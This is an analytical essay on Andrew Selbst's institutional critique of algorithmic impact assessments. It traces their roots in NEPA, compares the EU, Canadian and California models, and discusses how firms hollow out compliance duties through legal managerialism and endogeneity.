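# Andrew Selbst's institutional analysis of algorithmic impact assessments

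## Impact assessments and the question Selbst asks about them

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a process in which a developer investigates a system's likely harms before anyone uses it, records the findings, and publishes them or reports them to a regulator. For instance, before any employer used a firm's software for ranking job applicants, the firm would have to check whether the rankings disadvantage any group of people. It would also have to record what it tested and why it chose its design.

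The firm does this checking itself, though, and has a financial interest in the result. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asks how those conditions affect the duty. His answer differs for the duty's two aims. The first, here called the design goal, is to make developers consider social harms early enough to change the system. The second, the knowledge goal, is to produce a record of decisions, reasons and tests that supports accountability and later policy.

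Selbst expects the design goal to suffer. Firms have room for discretion, they worry about liability and profit, and they can use the room to hollow the duty out. In his view the design goal will work only in organizations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance", Selbst writes. The knowledge goal is sturdier, because a partial record still teaches policymakers something. (He isn't content with paperwork, however. He also wants minimum substantive standards, meaning concrete requirements about outcomes or covered harms that a firm must meet however good its documents are.)

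### The environmental original

The model for algorithmic impact assessments is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. NEPA requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions and, if those effects are significant, to write a detailed environmental impact statement (EIS).

In the classic procedure, the agency announces the project and asks the public what the study should cover. It then examines the foreseeable effects of the project and its alternatives, publishes a draft, takes comments, and issues a final statement that responds to them before making its decision. The procedure has involved private companies from the start, since a private project that needs a federal permit or federal money can trigger the same duty.

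The agency does not have to pick the least harmful option. The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980) illustrates this. The case concerned 160 low-income apartments planned for a plot on Manhattan's Upper West Side known as Site 30. The project did not need a full EIS, but NEPA still required the Department of Housing and Urban Development to study alternatives, and an appeals court sent the department back to do so. The department then reported that another plot, Site 9, would be better "from the standpoint of social environmental impact", because Site 30 would concentrate public housing in one strip of the neighborhood. It kept Site 30 anyway because moving would have delayed the project by two years.

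The appeals court thought this was wrong and held that environmental factors deserved "determinative weight". The Supreme Court reversed without a full hearing, reasoning that the department had considered the consequences and that "NEPA requires no more". Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, objecting that the majority was leaving judges the "essentially mindless task" of checking that an agency had considered environmental factors, even if the agency had in effect decided to ignore them. He argued that courts must still strike down arbitrary decisions, though he did not think NEPA dictated the greener choice. He considered it a hard question whether delay alone could justify rejecting a site that the department itself ranked higher. The majority replied that the appeals court had never found the department's decision arbitrary and had simply reordered the department's priorities.

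The Supreme Court has stayed on that course. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* (Lazarus 2025) counts eighteen NEPA cases in the Court's history, all of which the environmental plaintiffs lost. They had won in the court below each time, which makes the record a bit less damning. Lower courts were plainly enforcing the statute with some vigor, and the Supreme Court was choosing which of their rulings to review.

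The eighteenth case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), went further. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, built mainly to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The board had held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and produced a statement and supporting documents totalling over 3,600 pages. An appeals court still found the study inadequate, saying the board had not looked hard enough at the extra drilling upstream and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway would cause.

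All eight participating justices sided with the railway, but for different reasons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reasoned narrowly that the board could not lawfully reject the railway because of what the trains would carry, so it did not need to study the cargo's consequences. The five-justice majority, led by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, described NEPA as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", a phrase quoted by Columbia Law School's climate law blog. It held that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on what an EIS covers and in how much detail, and that an agency may leave out the effects of projects separate in time or place.

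*Strycker's Bay* leaves the final choice to the agency on the assumption that a proper study exists, whereas *Seven County* gives the agency wide latitude over the study itself. *Seven County* is the more worrying precedent for anyone who hopes to learn things from AIAs modeled on NEPA, because a body that sets the scope of its own assessment can leave awkward issues out of the record.

By late 2026 the procedure had also lost much of its common framework. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that wrote NEPA's government-wide rules, removed them through an interim rule in February 2025 and confirmed the removal in January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Each agency now follows its own rules or non-binding guidance. Several agencies have made publishing a draft statement optional and given the public fewer chances to comment. In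 June 2026 the Council also withdrew eighteen older guidance memos.

Congress has gone in the same direction. On November 19, 2026, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a permitting bill that limits the duration of lawsuits and the scope and length of NEPA reviews (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1 (KBFT, *Roll Call*, 2026). Two days later it was awaiting President Trump's signature (Sweeney, *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026).

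The Harvard program says the NEPA procedure did improve many agency decisions by bringing out facts about a project's design or its alternatives. But when people speak of a "NEPA model" for algorithms, they mean the older NEPA, with its published drafts and comment periods.

### Three ways to assess an algorithm

Selbst sorts the AIA proposals of the time into three groups, the first based on NEPA. He had made such a proposal himself in a 2017 article on big-data policing. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) wrote *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* for the think tank AI Now, offering a framework for public agencies in general. The European Parliament's research service later based its own version on theirs.

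An assessment of this type could run to hundreds of pages. The developer would explain the design process in its own words, including the reasonable alternatives and why it rejected them, then publish a draft, take comments and issue a final version that answers them. Length is a known weakness of the environmental impact statements on which these assessments are modeled. Federal rules used to cap even extraordinary statements at 300 pages, but agencies exceeded the cap, and critics have long complained that the National Environmental Policy Act rewards quantity of information over quality. Proposals for these assessments mostly target government bodies because American law usually requires governments, but not companies, to give public notice and take comments.

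The second model is Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) whenever the processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The organization must describe the processing systematically, justify it, and explain how it will reduce the risks. The official guidance on "high risk" is so broad that, according to some scholars, almost every machine-learning system would need a DPIA. Legal scholars disagree about whether a DPIA amounts to an AIA. Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri argue that it does, once Article 35 is read together with the regulation's other rights and oversight powers. Alessandro Mantelero thinks the article fails to deal adequately with the ethical and social issues that AI raises.

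A DPIA is about as broad as a NEPA-style assessment. It doesn't expressly require companies to describe the alternatives they rejected, although the duty to list protective measures might lead them to include many of these. The larger difference is how public the process is. Guidance recommends publishing a summary, but the law doesn't require companies to publish anything, and they work with data protection authorities instead of responding to public comments.

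Selbst wants a lot from the record, but he is fairly relaxed about the European model letting firms keep their assessments private. Publication can expose trade secrets, comment periods are slow and burdensome, and a firm that expects its rivals and critics to read the assessment has good reason to write it vaguely. He mainly wants someone to be able to hold the firm to account, and he thinks a regulator could pass on the lessons by distilling many private assessments into public reports. This would be demanding for the regulator, which would have to write those reports and also resist capture by the companies it works with in private. Selbst acknowledges that the danger of capture grows when the public can't see the documents.

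The third model comes from Canada, the only country that already had something called an AIA in operation in 2021. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal agency that wants to automate decisions answers around 60 questions, once before it builds the system and again before the system goes live. The questions cover, among other things, the agency's motives for automating, the stakes of the decisions, the sources of the data and the degree of human involvement. Most are multiple choice and carry points. The total places the system in one of four impact levels, and each higher level requires stricter measures to reduce harm. The agency's written answers earn no points, but the government posts them online. Compliance may have been patchy. Selbst cites a 2021 Canadian press report in which the privacy commissioner said that the defence department had skirted the rules.

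Selbst thinks the NEPA and DPIA models could be compatible with both goals. He considers the Canadian model much less compatible, mainly because fixed questions can't reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

Legislators have since written assessment duties that fit none of the three exactly. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires impact assessments from organizations that use high-risk systems. Neither duty had taken effect by the end of 2025. The European Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, Colorado had moved its start date from February to June 2026, and both timetables could still change.

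### Audits, voluntary assessments and the limits of the inquiry

People often discuss algorithmic audits alongside AIAs, and some scholars argue that only audits can restrain companies. But "audit" covers several different activities. It can mean checking a system against a list of best practices, or feeding it test cases and comparing the outputs, much as fair-housing investigators send matched applicants to a landlord. In finance, it can mean regulators watching a company's practices closely over a long period. Roughly, an audit tends to check specific things, often after the system is in use, while an AIA starts before use and has the developer explain its thinking. But some audits run throughout development, so the two can overlap.

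Voluntary assessments differ from AIAs in a simpler way, in that no law requires them. They can be good, and may match mandatory ones in substance. In 2016 a group of researchers on algorithmic fairness published a "social impact statement" for algorithms, with probing questions for developers to answer during design, before launch and after launch. Selbst thinks well of it as a guide. He thinks much less of Facebook's human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, which the company commissioned only after its platform had helped to spread incitement to genocide. He objects that a firm can start a voluntary assessment too late or drop it, and that the self-regulatory industry around "AI ethics" was already failing to address the social problems that AIAs are for.

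Selbst classifies processes by what they do rather than what they are called. He thinks any definition of "audit" or "impact assessment" would be contested, and that settling on one would not improve anyone's software. For his purposes, a process counts as an impact assessment if it begins early, asks the developer open-ended questions, and makes the developer accountable to someone for the answers. This seems right, and it matters in practice because a statute could use the term "impact assessment" throughout and still lack all three features.

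Selbst also limits the inquiry to private firms, although impact assessments began in government and two of his three models lean heavily toward it. He grants that AIAs may suit the public sector better, but holds that it would need a separate analysis. Private companies build almost all AI systems, including those that governments use, and mostly in secret. They have the expertise and information that an assessment needs, so they will inevitably play a part in governing themselves. He worries about what a company does with that role, particularly how it recasts a legal duty in terms of its own priorities, such as efficiency and risk.

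Selbst calls AIAs an "achievable second-best approach" and says they will probably not be "effective enough to be the final word on policy". For some technologies, such as facial recognition, he accepts that lawmakers may need to act at once and more aggressively. He also takes seriously the political objection that reformers "may get only one bite at the apple" and shouldn't use it on a stopgap. He concedes that a reader convinced of this might reasonably reject AIAs altogether. He replies that, because the public knows so little about which design decisions cause which harms, tougher rules written today would be "operating partly in the dark", would have unintended consequences, and would probably meet more resistance from industry.

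## Why making firms record what they know could help

Selbst thinks impact assessments are most useful when a project has "unknown and hard-to-measure impacts on society", its developers know enough to estimate those impacts but have too little incentive to do so, and the public has "no other means" of finding out. He believes algorithms fit this description. He also argues, mainly through three examples, that existing liability law works badly while this information is missing. If he is right, making firms record what they know is worthwhile even before anyone knows what a stricter rule should require.

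The premises hold up fairly well. The harms are hard to trace, since a hiring tool's bias may come from the outcome it predicts, the data behind it, the labels on that data or the way employers use it. Outsiders also struggle to get information. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, two legal scholars whom Selbst cites, requested records about algorithms that governments use, and only Allegheny County answered fully. Researchers who wanted to know how hiring-software companies deal with bias had to piece it together from the companies' public statements. As for incentives, a firm that never tests for bias saves the cost of testing and avoids the trouble that finding bias would bring.

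"No other means" slightly overstates the case, because outsiders can sometimes test a finished system with made-up cases. Such tests show only how the system behaves, not which other designs the firm considered or why it dropped them.

### A hiring tool and a cancer test

The missing designs matter most in the hiring example. A computer can't look for a "good employee", so developers have to pick something it can predict, such as sales, length of employment or performance review scores. These choices are all defensible, but they will favor somewhat different groups of people.

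Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against discrimination at work, lets applicants challenge a practice that disadvantages a protected group even if the employer meant no harm. Once an applicant shows the disadvantage, the employer can reply that the practice serves a business need, and the applicant can answer that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Selbst reads these last two steps as an indirect test of whether the employer was at fault.

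Suppose an employer replaces interviews with a model that ranks applicants by predicted sales. The model disadvantages one group, but less than the interviewers did. Selbst expects the employer would win if sued. But if a still fairer model was possible, perhaps one that predicts length of employment instead, whether the employer was at fault for not using it depends on facts inside the firm. These include whether the developers tested other targets, whether they knew of a better dataset and what it would have cost, and, if the employer bought the software off the shelf, whether it compared products. When Selbst was writing, no regulation gave firms a reason to run these tests or record this information. An algorithmic impact assessment would require them to do both before launch, which would make a later lawsuit possible.

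A complete record wouldn't settle every such case. Selbst concedes that there is no agreement on when a subtle design choice becomes wrongful discrimination, and he thinks courts hesitate to call an employer a discriminator when its model improves on what came before. His second reason for wanting AIAs is therefore that they can push developers to reduce a disparity without anyone having to prove blame. He draws on the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that race isn't a single fact that one can change in a model while holding everything else constant, because schooling, wealth and work history already carry its effects. It may therefore be more productive to reduce the unequal results than to argue about how much of them race "caused".

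In the loan example, too, a lender can explain a refusal by naming either the factor that weighed most or the one the borrower could most easily change, and a regulator can't judge that choice without knowing the reasons for it.

The medical example is about negligence, the legal rule that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Selbst imagines a cancer that a reasonable doctor would always catch but that doctors in practice miss in 20% of patients. Each of those patients has a malpractice claim. A hospital then adopts an AI that misses only 15%, though doctors can't tell when it is wrong. Using the AI saves lives, so no court would call the hospital negligent for relying on it, and the 15% of patients whose cancer it misses have no remedy.

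Suing the manufacturer wouldn't help the patient much. Product liability depends on whether the product has a defect, and an AI with a 15% error rate is working as expected when it gets 15% of cases wrong. The patient would have to argue that theirs wasn't one of the cases the AI was expected to get wrong, which makes no sense.

Invented figures can illustrate how documentation could help. Suppose 1,000 patients have the cancer, and 200 of them also have another condition that makes their scans harder for the AI to read. The AI misses 10% of cancers in the larger group and 35% in the smaller one. That is 80 plus 70, or 150 in all, which matches the 15% in the example. Doctors working alone miss 20% in both groups, or 200 in all. If the developer has tested the groups separately and the hospital has the results, the AI can read the larger group's scans and doctors can read the rest. Together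 they miss 80 plus 40, or 120, which lowers the overall miss rate to 12% without any improvement to the AI.

The legal gap only partly closes. The 40 patients whom the doctors miss have a malpractice claim again, but the 80 whom the AI misses still don't, because the AI is still the better reader for their group. In court, the record would matter most if a hospital had ignored it and let the AI read everyone's scans. The gain also depends on doctors doing better than the AI in the smaller group, since the record would save nobody if the same condition made doctors miss 35% as well.

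(Medical devices may turn out to be a special case. Selbst notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already reviews devices before sale and was updating its procedures for AI in 2021. He thinks AIAs would complement that review or could borrow from it.)

### From lost customers to credit scores

The hiring questions assume that developers make identifiable choices for identifiable reasons. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) show such choices from inside a company. One of them spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce business with a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collects the details of people with poor credit who want to buy a car and sells these "leads" to car dealers, but doesn't lend money.

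CarCorp wanted fewer of its customers, the dealers, to cancel. Its project manager thought better leads would keep them, so the team had to decide what made a lead good. They decided a lead was good if a dealer could arrange financing for the person. Since dealers differ in whom they approve, the team then had to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said they couldn't match people to dealers without that information.

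Credit scores looked like a reasonable substitute. CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because the law barred it from getting exact scores without each person's consent. Its suppliers also used different ranges. The business analysts then said that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, based on market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth. So the project's goal changed from "reduce customer loss" to "predict a credit score above 500". The best models did slightly better than a coin flip, free government data on incomes didn't help, and the company halted the work.

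Passi and Barocas say the people involved didn't explicitly debate the ethics of any of this. Yet each change of target would have changed how borrowers were treated. Matching would have given almost everyone a chance with some dealer. The cut-off would have dropped everyone below 500, some of whom dealers might have financed in the past. But matching isn't clearly fairer, because it would have copied whatever biases the dealers already had, while the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they usually passed over.

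Selbst wants AIAs that would let a reader reconstruct this whole story. Most of what the reader would need is mundane, such as the fact that dealers had no good reason to share their approvals, or that the team couldn't tell whether commercial credit data was worth buying without buying it first. So the record has to cover ordinary business decisions, not just the ones somebody labeled ethical. The CarCorp team might have had little to write about which ethical risks they had weighed, but they could have filled several pages on what they set out to predict, what they switched to and why.

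Most firms are unlikely to produce anything this good. Passi and Barocas had more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes, and they had no stake in making CarCorp look careful. The project also ended before launch, so a duty to assess systems before use might never have produced a record of it.

Selbst also discusses a system that did launch, Sepsis Watch, which warns staff at Duke University's hospital about sepsis, a dangerous condition that develops quickly. He cites an account by Mark Sendak and colleagues that gives reasons for the tool's design that nobody could recover by testing the finished software. The team explained why it put speed ahead of making the tool's workings understandable. It also explained that nurses screen the alerts before deciding whether to escalate them because an earlier tool had gone off so often that staff grew tired of it.

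### Early, open-ended and accountable

Selbst requires three features of an AIA: early timing, open-ended questions, and accountability for the result. Early timing serves the design goal because a bias is easier to fix in a new product than in one that has been running for years. He argues that the knowledge goal needs it too, because design choices interact in hidden ways. Once a complex system has gone wrong, it may be impossible to work out which choice was responsible unless somebody wrote down the choices and the alternatives when the choices were made.

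Selbst argues for open-ended questions by comparing two ways of asking about data. Canada's form, as it stood in 2021, used menus or yes/no boxes to find out whether the system would use personal information, whether its data came from several sources, and who controlled and collected the data. He would instead ask developers to describe every source, where it came from, who controls it, why they chose it and what effects they expect from that choice.

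Suppose the developer of a biased hiring tool fills in the Canadian form, answering "yes" to using personal information and "no" to using several data sources. A regulator can't tell from these answers whether the personal information reduced or increased the bias, or whether the developer used one source because no others existed, the others cost too much, or nobody looked. Developers also had to state the project's sector, but they all got the same questions regardless of their answer.

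Fixed questions can miss the harm altogether. Selbst cites *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satirical paper in which Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin imagine an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into food. The three run the algorithm through the usual checks and certify it as fair, accountable and transparent.

Selbst concludes that closed questions fail entirely at the goal of producing knowledge, which seems too harsh. Even tick-box answers would show a government, for example, how many of its systems rely on data from private companies. They are also easy to compare, while open answers are slow to read and easy to pad. Selbst is right that tick boxes can't record reasons, but a form could use them for counting and open questions for reasons.

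Accountability means that somebody can judge whether the firm did the assessment properly and can act if it didn't. Selbst also supports letting a regulator read the documents in private by citing Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's argument that openness can mislead, and that it corrects nothing unless someone can act on what they learn. He favors whichever arrangement gets firms to do the assessment properly, and he expects companies to cooperate more with a flexible, less public process.

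Giving the records only to a regulator suits policy learning better than it suits the liability problems with which Selbst opens his case. In his own examples, doctors need the error rates to decide which patients to handle themselves and which to leave to the AI, and a rejected applicant needs the record to bring a lawsuit. US courts can make a company hand over documents during a lawsuit, but the applicant first needs enough evidence to bring one. A sensible rule would probably send the full reasoning to the regulator and the error rates to anyone who has to rely on the system.

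### California's version

California now requires something similar of private companies, under consumer privacy regulations that took effect on January 1, 2026. A business must assess the risks before it starts processing personal information in a way that poses a significant risk to people's privacy. The triggers include selling personal information and training or using automated tools for "significant decisions", according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026).

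The timing is good for new systems. Training triggers the assessment requirement, so a company has to do the assessment before it trains such a tool, when changes are still easier to make. It may already have chosen what to predict, though, as CarCorp's team did several times. For processing that began before 2026, companies have until December 31, 2027, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). An assessment of a system that has been running for years can't meet the early-timing requirement, however thorough it is.

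The regulator will routinely receive much less than the full assessment. By April 1, 2028, companies must attest to the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) that they completed the required assessments and submit a summary of them, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). After that they report annually. The submission describes the processing and the categories of personal information involved, as Skadden's *California's Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements* (2026) explains. This description resembles the Canadian menus more than the open question about data. An agency could learn that a company ranks job applicants using their work histories without learning what else the company tried.

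The full report will contain the company's reasons, if the company wrote them down. Companies must hand it over when the agency or the state's attorney general demands it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025). This is real accountability, roughly of the private kind Selbst favors, but the agency has to decide from thin summaries which reports are worth reading. The law firm Skadden also warns companies that descriptions that are too detailed or too loosely worded may attract regulators or support lawsuits. That is reasonable advice for clients, but it discourages the detail that makes a record useful.

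Nobody will know how much the agency learns until the first submissions arrive. The rules look fairly settled for now. On December 4, 2026, the agency, now called CalPrivacy, opened a new round of rulemaking on signals that let people opt out of the sale of their data, and its announcement did not mention risk assessments (CalPrivacy, 2026).

### Forecasts that nobody checks

Environmental law raises an objection to the knowledge goal. In *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argues that agencies seldom check the forecasts in their impact statements against what happens afterwards. If he is right, an agency can write statements for decades without learning how accurate its predictions are.

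An AIA would keep much of its value even if developers foresaw the results poorly. A court would still need to know which models the developers tried in the hiring case, and why CarCorp switched to credit scores.

But Selbst also wants policymakers to learn which design decisions lead to which harms, which requires knowing what harms occurred. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that an assessment before launch draws on earlier uses, test results and accounts of how developers built the system. Finding out what the system caused requires an assessment after launch. A regulator with 500 AIAs but no data on outcomes would know what the firms expected to happen but couldn't check whether it did.

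Acting on an unchecked record can even do harm. In the invented cancer figures, the AI's 35% miss rate for the smaller group would come from the developer's tests. Suppose the hospital's own patients are easier to diagnose than the test patients, so the true rate is 15%, or 30 of the 200. Because the hospital trusts the document, it would still give those patients to doctors, who would miss 40.

Selbst recognizes that regulators must learn how design choices work in practice, and the 2016 social impact statement he recommends has developers answer its questions again after launch. But follow-up isn't one of his three required features, and it probably should be a fourth. In some ways, follow-up should be easier for software than for a highway or a dam, because a hiring system can log how it ranked every applicant. The log can't include every outcome, though, because an employer never learns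 how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

California requires companies to review and update their assessments every three years, and within 45 days of a material change, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA* (2026). A company might revise the text without comparing its old predictions with the results. But it must also keep each assessment for five years or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer, so the agency could demand the earlier version and make the comparison itself.

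## How firms reshape the rules they carry out

An AIA depends on what developers know, so a law requiring one has to leave them some freedom over what to test and how to describe the results. Legal scholars call this collaborative governance, in which public authorities rely on firms' expertise and cooperation while still overseeing them.

Collaborative governance grew out of complaints that government rules were rigid, too uniform and short on expertise. Its supporters would rather have the government set goals, let each firm work out how to meet them, and learn from the different approaches. They don't regard this as self-regulation, because an agency or a court can still step in.

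They also propose ways to keep firms honest. Penalties can escalate, so that a firm accepts a small fine to avoid a ruinous one. A law can also make the default so unpleasant that firms cooperate to escape it. Bradley Karkkainen sees the full environmental impact statement as such a default because it is costly, and a project that follows accepted practices can submit a much shorter document instead. Selbst suggests that an AIA law could likewise excuse firms from a full assessment if they build their systems in ways that regulators have already judged adequate. These methods work only if the regulator can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

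### Capture, managerialism and endogeneity

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. For example, a law might require companies that sell hiring software to assess and reduce unfair effects on applicants, but the agency's staff might grow close to the companies and start approving whatever they submit.

Legal managerialism happens inside a company, and it can happen even when the agency regulating the company is fully independent. The company reinterprets the law's aims to fit its own priorities, such as efficiency, risk and profit. For example, its compliance team might focus on the likelihood of a lawsuit, even though the law was about people being turned away unfairly.

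Legal endogeneity is the further step in which the companies' version of the law becomes its accepted meaning. For example, most vendors might adopt the same ten-page template, and a decade later a judge might treat a completed template as proof that a vendor did its duty, even though nobody bribed or lobbied the judge.

The term comes from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley. In *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity* (2004), she describes a cycle that begins with broad, ambiguous civil rights law. US statutes forbid discrimination at work without telling employers which offices or procedures to set up, so employers have to find out from somebody what compliance looks like. The cycle then has six stages:

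1. Lawyers and consultants tell employers what the law requires. They often exaggerate the threat, partly because a frightened employer buys more advice.
2. Employers create compliance structures, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and copy one another's.
3. Managers give the law its everyday meaning inside the organization. A complaint about racism may become a personality conflict.
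4. Employees and employers form their ideas of what the law promises, and may come to think that having a procedure is the same as complying.
5. Some grievances turn into legal disputes, in which employers' lawyers point to the procedures as evidence of fairness.
6. Judges defer to the procedures, which gives lawyers and consultants something new to recommend.

The danger comes from symbolic structures, which are offices, policies or procedures that signal compliance whether or not they serve the law's purpose. For example, outsiders can't easily tell an excellent grievance procedure from a useless one.

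### How judges treated employers' policies

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last stage on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges deferred more over time, and were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power or when the ruling turned on something that can't be observed directly, such as an employer's intent. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to test whether employers won more often when judges deferred.

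The researchers drew every fiftieth case, in date order, from about 51,000 district and appeals court opinions. Trained law students coded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure, from harassment policies to layoff plans. They recorded deference only when a judge used a structure as evidence of nondiscrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. Even a minimal examination kept an opinion out of that category, so the figures are probably low.

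*Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984) illustrates what they were counting. An appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination, pointing out that the employee had never used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". The court also accepted that he had lost his job in a staff reduction, although he was the only person the hospital dismissed.

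District court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the researchers found no deference before 1980, but found it in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s.

Employees won at least something in 43% of the opinions. In Krieger and colleagues' statistical model, each structure a judge deferred to was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of such a win. For an employee who otherwise had a 43% chance, that would mean a chance of about 20%. Deference was almost as bad for employees as a finding, after real scrutiny, that the structure was adequate, and it was nearly twice as common.

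None of this proves that deference made employees lose. A judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention the grievance procedure to make the opinion look solid. Krieger and colleagues reply that the link was just as strong in 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a case without a trial, all involving claims of intentional discrimination. At that stage the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee, and the researchers doubt that judges would break the rule on purpose. That isn't fully convincing, since a judge who thought a case was weak would still need something to write. (Weak cases are a problem for the numbers in general. The model takes account of the employee's sex, race and occupation and the type of claim, but it has no measure of how good the evidence was.)

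The association was also stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees, so conservative judges looking for excuses to side with employers can't explain it. The researchers point out that, whichever way the causation runs, employers will learn that courts accept procedures nobody has examined and will have little reason to build better ones.

### Privacy as a business risk

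Ari Waldman, a legal scholar whose work Selbst draws on, finds a similar pattern in privacy. The law sets up procedures to protect people's rights, and companies hollow out those procedures as they carry them out. Waldman also finds that companies take data security more seriously than consumer privacy because they see more clearly how security affects profits.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan observe much the same business framing but view it more favorably. They found that companies judged privacy by what consumers expected. They argue that a company takes privacy more seriously once it is part of the company's analysis of its own risks, and that privacy works better day to day when staff regard it as an ordinary, apolitical business requirement. On this view, regulators should use managerialism by making the decent choice the profitable one.

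Both accounts could be right about different harms. If thieves steal a customer database, the company suffers along with its customers, so it has its own reasons to prevent the theft. But it may lose nothing if it builds profiles that its customers never learn about.

Hiring software looks more like the profiles. The vendor's customer is the employer, not the applicant, just as CarCorp's customers were the dealers, not the borrowers. A rejected applicant can't take their business elsewhere. So Bamberger and Mulligan's optimism doesn't transfer easily to AIAs, except where unfair rejections would embarrass the employer or get it sued.

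Julie Cohen, another legal scholar, offers a more radical critique, which traces the problem less to firms than to law itself. In her account, market thinking has spread through the legal system, and even courts now put efficiency ahead of justice when they settle disputes. Lawmakers like collaborative governance, she argues, because they already accept that market goals come first. If she is right, careful drafting won't fix AIAs, because the drafters share the assumption that causes the problem.

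Selbst grants that the strong form of this argument might mean giving up on assessments that leave companies discretion, but he doesn't think either Cohen's or Edelman's argument requires that conclusion. He wants lawmakers to resist the market framing by demanding certain outcomes even when no firm could profit from them. This proposal describes what lawmakers ought to do more than it answers Cohen, who could reasonably ask why they would start doing so now.

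### From AI ethics to impact assessments

By 2021, technology companies had already gone through something like Edelman's cycle, without any law to comply with. Selbst traces it using the stages in Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, which have different names from those in the 2004 paper. He also uses research by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd on the employees responsible for ethics inside these companies.

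Investors first pressed employees who worked on ethics to treat it as a way of avoiding losses, and to adopt only practices that wouldn't hurt profits. Companies then produced checklists and toolkits, appointed ethics officers and set up review boards, any of which might be substantive or hollow. They recast moral questions about their effect on the world as technical faults that better design could fix, preferably with a tool they could also sell. Finally, they used these efforts to regain public trust, a practice critics call ethics washing.

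Selbst doesn't think anyone has to act in bad faith for a firm to reshape the rules it carries out. These firms exist to build and sell technology, and ethics is at best a secondary mission. People working on AI fairness told Michael Madaio and colleagues something similar. Their companies said they supported fairness, but the workers struggled to justify spending time and money on it because it didn't improve the figures management cared about most.

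The comparison covers only part of the cycle, because no judge had to decide whether an ethics board satisfied a legal duty. The AI evidence is about what happens inside firms, and the evidence about courts comes from employment cases up to 1999.

Still, Selbst sees good reason to expect the same of AIAs. An AIA law has to be somewhat vague because it is meant to use the firm's own expertise, and it leaves the firm's commercial priorities unchanged. Older kinds of assessment offer some support for this view. Advocates of voluntary privacy assessments often promote them as a way to save money and avoid embarrassment. In a review of social impact assessment, Ana Maria Esteves, Daniel Franks and Frank Vanclay report that developers tend to produce documents that only just satisfy the regulator, which often lacks the resources to check quality.

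Edelman's last stage would be especially damaging here. A good AIA could give a rejected applicant the evidence to sue an employer, but the employer could also present a superficial one in court as a sign of good faith. If the judge treated it as the judge in *Grubb* treated the grievance procedure, the applicant would be worse off than if the AIA had never existed.

Selbst briefly mentions hiring outsiders to do the assessment. He grants that this may change the incentives, but doubts that it would change them enough. The assessors would depend on the industry for their income, and a reputation for being friendly would bring them more work. He saw signs of this in algorithmic auditing, where some auditors offered to collaborate with the companies they audited, and companies used audits for publicity. His objection depends on firms choosing and paying their assessors, so it would be much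 weaker if a regulator did both.

### A floor, and what it can measure

Selbst proposes adding minimum substantive standards, so that firms can't comply through good paperwork alone. Because Edelman's cycle depends on ambiguity to start, Selbst would remove the ambiguity where it matters most and leave firms flexibility above the minimum. He thinks precision would also help in court. Judges stripped the National Environmental Policy Act of its substantive force partly because they didn't want to replace an agency's judgment with their own, and a clear enough standard would leave little need for them to do so.

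Employment research gives this some support. Krieger and colleagues cite work by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly on what raises the number of women and minority managers. Agreements that made employers answerable for goals and timetables were effective, while diversity training and diversity evaluations did little. This at least partly answers a question that *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, raises about when symbolic structures might work.

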